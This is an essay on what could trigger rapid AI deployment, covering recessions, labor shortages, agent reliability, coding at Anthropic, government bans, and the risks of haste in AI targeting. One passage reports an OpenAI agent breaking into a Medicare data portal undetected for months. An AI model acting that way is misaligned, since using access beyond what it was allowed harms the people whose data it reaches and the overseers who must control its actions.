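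The act may not last in its present form. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that it would expire in December. A House bill, which the Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to 0, would renew the act until 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

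### Recessions and automation

Some economists think that firms automate in bursts, when business is bad. Suppose the owner of the fan workshop needs two of the ten workers for a year to plan a better layout, which cuts output from 200 fans a week to 160. The owner loses 40 sales a week if customers want 200 fans, but none if they want only 160, and in that case the two workers would otherwise have little to do. Economists call this a pit-stop theory of recessions. Layoffs are also easier to justify in a slump, and weak firms with old methods close.

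There is good American evidence for such bursts. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that between 1980 and 2017 the country lost routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, mainly around recessions. Hershbein and Kahn's *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* compared online job advertisements from before and after the Great Recession of 2007–09. Employers raised their skill requirements more in the metropolitan areas the recession hit hardest, and this change was accompanied by more capital investment. The effect was strongest in routine office jobs, which are among those language models could most easily do.

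The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, more than six years after the recession ended, which suggests that employers were not just being choosier because so many people were applying. Choosiness also would not explain the extra investment. Falling employment in routine work is not a pure measure of automation, however, because firms can also move routine jobs abroad. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* treats machines and overseas labor as parts of the same change.

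The most serious objection to the idea that recessions speed up automation comes from Europe. Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, compared industries in 15 countries by how much their value added fell in the Great Recession. In the hardest-hit industries, routine employment grew by around 2 percentage points a year more than in the least affected ones. Automation slowed in the hardest-hit industries, where investment fell, including in information technology, and workers used computers less.

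The fan workshop could go the same way. An owner who has lost a fifth of the orders may not have the money to buy motors or know when customers will return. The owner may then lay off the two workers instead of asking them to plan. Rabensteiner and Guschanski cite research finding that trouble getting finance largely explains why patenting fell so much in the American areas that the Depression hit hardest. They attribute the difference between the continents partly to labor regulation, since a recession makes it much cheaper to replace workers where firing is easy. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a comparison of countries that differ in many other ways.

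The American result seems the better guide to AI deployment by American firms. A subscription to an AI service needs little capital, so a firm short of money can still afford one, though reorganizing around it costs more. But the aircraft plants Ilzetzki studied improved most when they had no slack, which is a reason for caution. Either a recession or a boom might be enough to set off rapid deployment, since a recession gives managers spare time and a motive to save, and a boom gives them orders they cannot fill without AI.

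The United States was not in a recession in late 2026. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November and unemployment was 4.0 percent, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), but output had grown strongly in the third quarter. Hiring may have stalled because AI already lets firms manage with fewer people, or only because firms are cautious, and these figures can't distinguish between the two.

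The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). If a collapse in AI investment caused the next recession, AI companies would struggle to pay for better models just as their customers were looking for savings. But chips already installed would still work, and their owners would probably rent them out for less. Use of existing models could therefore grow while spending on new ones fell, which is one way a capability overhang could close.

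### Firms built around AI

A company that starts with AI has no old process to keep running while it builds a new one. Industries that were building new factories adopted small motors early for much the same reason. If enough customers move to such companies, their methods can spread through an industry even if no established firm adopts them.

In an earlier version of their study, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) attributed the rise in skill requirements both to changes within firms and to newer firms replacing older ones. Dutta, who summarized the research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that they favored the idea that the recession closed less productive firms while modern ones survived. The closure of car plants in the Depression is a similar but disputed case.

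New firms take time to replace established ones, even when they are much better. If firms built around AI have 1 percent of a market and double their share every year, they reach 32 percent after five years. Banks and hospitals also have licenses, customer records and reputations that a new company can't quickly copy. Established firms may get part of the benefit sooner by buying finished work, much as wartime aircraft makers had feeder plants build sections of their planes. A hospital could hire a billing company that runs mostly on AI agents and leave its own departments as they are.

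A price war would be a more reliable warning than a list of impressive new companies, because it would mean that the newcomers' costs were lower and that established firms had to respond. There is much less evidence for this trigger than for the others, though it could matter a great deal over a decade.

### Labor shortages

Employers who cannot fill a post have a reason to try AI, and there is nobody in the post to object. The Defense Department is short 24,000 people in a cybersecurity workforce of roughly 240,000, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). The department is making AI a compulsory part of the workforce's training and hiring people through realistic skills tests in which they may use AI. If the 240,000 includes the empty posts, each current worker would have to do about 11 percent more to cover them,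 which is a modest increase to expect from a tool that can write and test code.

So far the department has changed only its training and hiring rules, and no output figures show that AI has made up for any of the missing people. Attackers use AI too, so the workload may grow faster than the staff's ability to handle it.

Shortages can also slow AI deployment. When AI output needs expert checking and experts are scarce, there may be too few people to check it. A clinic short of radiologists could have AI read every scan overnight and still lack the staff to confirm the results. Checking was easier in wartime aircraft plants, where a supervisor could see whether a wing section fitted. Shortages should therefore speed up AI deployment most in work that is easy to check, such as answering routine questions.

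The sign to look for is that employers' backlogs shrink while they withdraw posts that have been vacant for years. Because national hiring has stalled, this could happen only in particular occupations for now.

### A shock that rules out the old way of working

When offices closed in 2020, people moved to remote work in days because they already had the tools at home. An equivalent shock for AI would have to make it impossible to work without AI while leaving AI available. Another pandemic wouldn't do that, since most people who work at home can still do their jobs without AI.

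Such a shock is most likely in cybersecurity. Attackers already use AI to find targets and unpatched flaws. If attacks came faster than people could read the warnings, defenders would have to let software respond on its own, even if they had doubts about it. Fake voices or documents that are easy to make could similarly end some ways of checking a customer's identity. Both are plausible, but neither has forced a large group of organizations to change at once.

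Emergencies also lead governments to suspend rules, as with the telehealth waivers, and this may be the more useful part of the pandemic precedent. Hegseth's board for removing barriers is an attempt to keep such waivers going without an emergency. A civilian regulator might let pharmacies use AI to process refills during a staffing crisis. If the service worked, the regulator might never fully restore the rule.

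### A product that needs no reorganization

Better AI could also speed up deployment by removing the need to learn new ways of working. ChatGPT users took up reasoning models quickly when GPT-5 began choosing the model for them. Something similar might happen with whole jobs if agents became reliable enough for firms to assign them work as they would an outside contractor.

Reliability can improve gradually and still cause a sudden change in how firms use AI. Suppose that checking a piece of work costs $50 and that an undetected mistake costs $1,000. Checking pays only if

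error rate × $1,000 > $50

which means an error rate above 5 percent. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will make at least one mistake in 18 percent of 20-step jobs, if its mistakes are independent, so the firm checks everything. At 99.9 percent per step, only 2 percent of the jobs contain a mistake, and the firm stops checking. The cost falls from $50 a job to an average loss of $20. More importantly, the number of jobs no longer depends on how many checkers the firm has, so it can run as many as it has customers and computing power for.

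Mistakes do much more harm in some kinds of work than in others, so different kinds of work would pass this point at different times. A wrong product description might cost a few dollars, while a wrong drug dose might kill someone. The result would be a series of small surges across the economy, unless one new model took many kinds of work past the point together. That is less far-fetched than it was in 2025, because scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen over the past year. But much of the gain would then come from the new model's ability rather than from unused capacity in older models.

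A seller's offer to pay for its agents' mistakes would be strong evidence that the point was near, because the seller would lose money if the agents made more mistakes than it expected.

### Has the release already happened in coding?

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. In the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times their 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

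Code is closer to an input than to a finished product. If writing code took 40 percent of an engineer's week and AI made it instant, the engineer could finish at most 67 percent more projects, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Some of the extra code is probably longer than it needs to be, or written for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Anthropic's agents also still have to wait for employees who are slow to answer them. The filing is strong evidence of rapid deployment but much weaker evidence of how much more the company gets done.

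It is also only partly a case of unused capacity, because the models improved during the same two years. Anthropic's data on how long users let Claude run suggest that some of the growth came from people learning to trust an ability the model already had. The rest came from new abilities that engineers used almost as soon as they arrived.

AI spread first in coding for several reasons, most of which do not apply elsewhere. Programmers can run a program to see if it works, and their tools keep every earlier version, so a bad change is easy to undo. Members of software teams already reviewed each other's changes, and agents could submit work through the same process, so teams needed little reorganization to start. The engineers building the models also used them for their own coding and could fix whatever annoyed them. Writing software does not require a license.

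Work that shares these features should be next. Data analysis has many of them, as does routine bookkeeping, where accounts have to balance. Teaching, nursing and negotiation have very few. The 90 percent figure is a poor forecast for the rest of the economy over the next year or two, but coding is unlikely to be an isolated case, since a good deal of office work already produces something a computer can test.

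### What could slow or reverse deployment

The government can restrict the use of AI as well as order it. In February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The administration then apparently dropped the threat, according to Lawfare. It declared the company a supply-chain risk and imposed a government-wide ban. Agencies announced that they would stop working with Anthropic, and private companies also began moving away from its products, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

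On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) connects this to an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The interruption lasted only 19 days, but a firm that had rebuilt its work around those models could not have known in advance how long it would last. A sensible firm would keep a second supplier or its old process, and both cost money. War contractors faced many design changes, but they did not have to worry that the government would suddenly take away their machine tools.

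Security incidents could have a similar effect. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) describes the reaction. The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor, but even a minor breach can lead to rules that apply to every firm using agents.

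Liability affects whether a firm needs to check an agent's work. If a court made the firm in the earlier example pay $5,000 for each mistake instead of $1,000, checking would be worth its cost at any error rate above 1 percent. The agent that made a mistake in 2 percent of its jobs would then need a human checker again. Clear rules could speed deployment even if they were strict, because firms and insurers could then put a price on the risk.

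Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll of October 2026. That alone doesn't stop companies from using it, and many of the people polled probably use it themselves. Opposition has more effect on projects that need public permission. After the November midterms, investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction, according to Reuters.

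Pentagon officials themselves cite the cost of computing as the limit. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that neither it nor industry had the capacity to put AI into everything, and that staff should use models no larger than the job requires. Rents for some chips have since fallen, so computing may be less of an obstacle for light use than he feared. The obstacle would return quickly if half a million heavy users each ran several agents.

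### What haste would put at risk

Hegseth told his department that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI systems that do things their users did not intend. The Iran war is the first large test of that judgment. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means hitting one about every 86 seconds. If each had needed an hour's review, around 42 people would have had to work around the clock. Planners had surely studied many of the targets beforehand, but a list of 13,000 in a month leaves far less time for that.

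Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as intended, but that their users may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders mistook the speed and number of strikes for progress toward winning. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab early in the war had already raised doubts about the push for AI targeting. The strike would be a warning about checking targets at that pace even if AI had no part in choosing the school.

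Rushing AI into civilian use would rarely kill people, but it could fail in the same way, with AI making more decisions than anyone can review and organizations counting those decisions instead of measuring results. Firms using the same model may also all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas accountants working by hand make different ones. Welded hulls had a similar weakness, because a single crack could spread.

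Losing the people who know the old method would be the hardest mistake to undo. A firm that keeps a few of them can survive a faulty model, a court ruling or a government ban. If it dismissed them all to cut costs in a recession, it would have to hire and train new workers during the emergency, as Willow Run did in 1942.

### Ranking the triggers

The table ranks the triggers by how strong the evidence is that each would speed deployment, not by how likely each is or how much output it would add.

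| Rank | Trigger | Early sign | What the rank rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A better product | Firms stop checking some kinds of work; sellers pay for mistakes | Evidence from coding and from GPT-5's release |
| 2 | State command | Orders to use AI spread from the military to other agencies and contractors | Evidence on use, though not on output |
| 3 | A shock that rules out the old method | Defenders let software respond to attacks without approval | Judgment: strong precedents, but none involving AI |
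| 4 | Recession | Clerical jobs disappear in a slump and do not return, while AI spending holds up | Judgment: American and European studies disagree |
| 5 | Labor shortage | Employers withdraw vacant posts and backlogs shrink | Judgment: mainly one study of wartime aircraft plants |
| 6 | Firms built around AI | A price war that established firms are losing | Evidence is thin, so the low rank says little about its importance |

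Ranking a better product above state command is also a judgment, and a reader who cares only about the next year might reverse the order, because a president can issue an order in a day. Recession and labor shortage rank close together, and a good study of how American firms used AI in a downturn could easily move recession to third.
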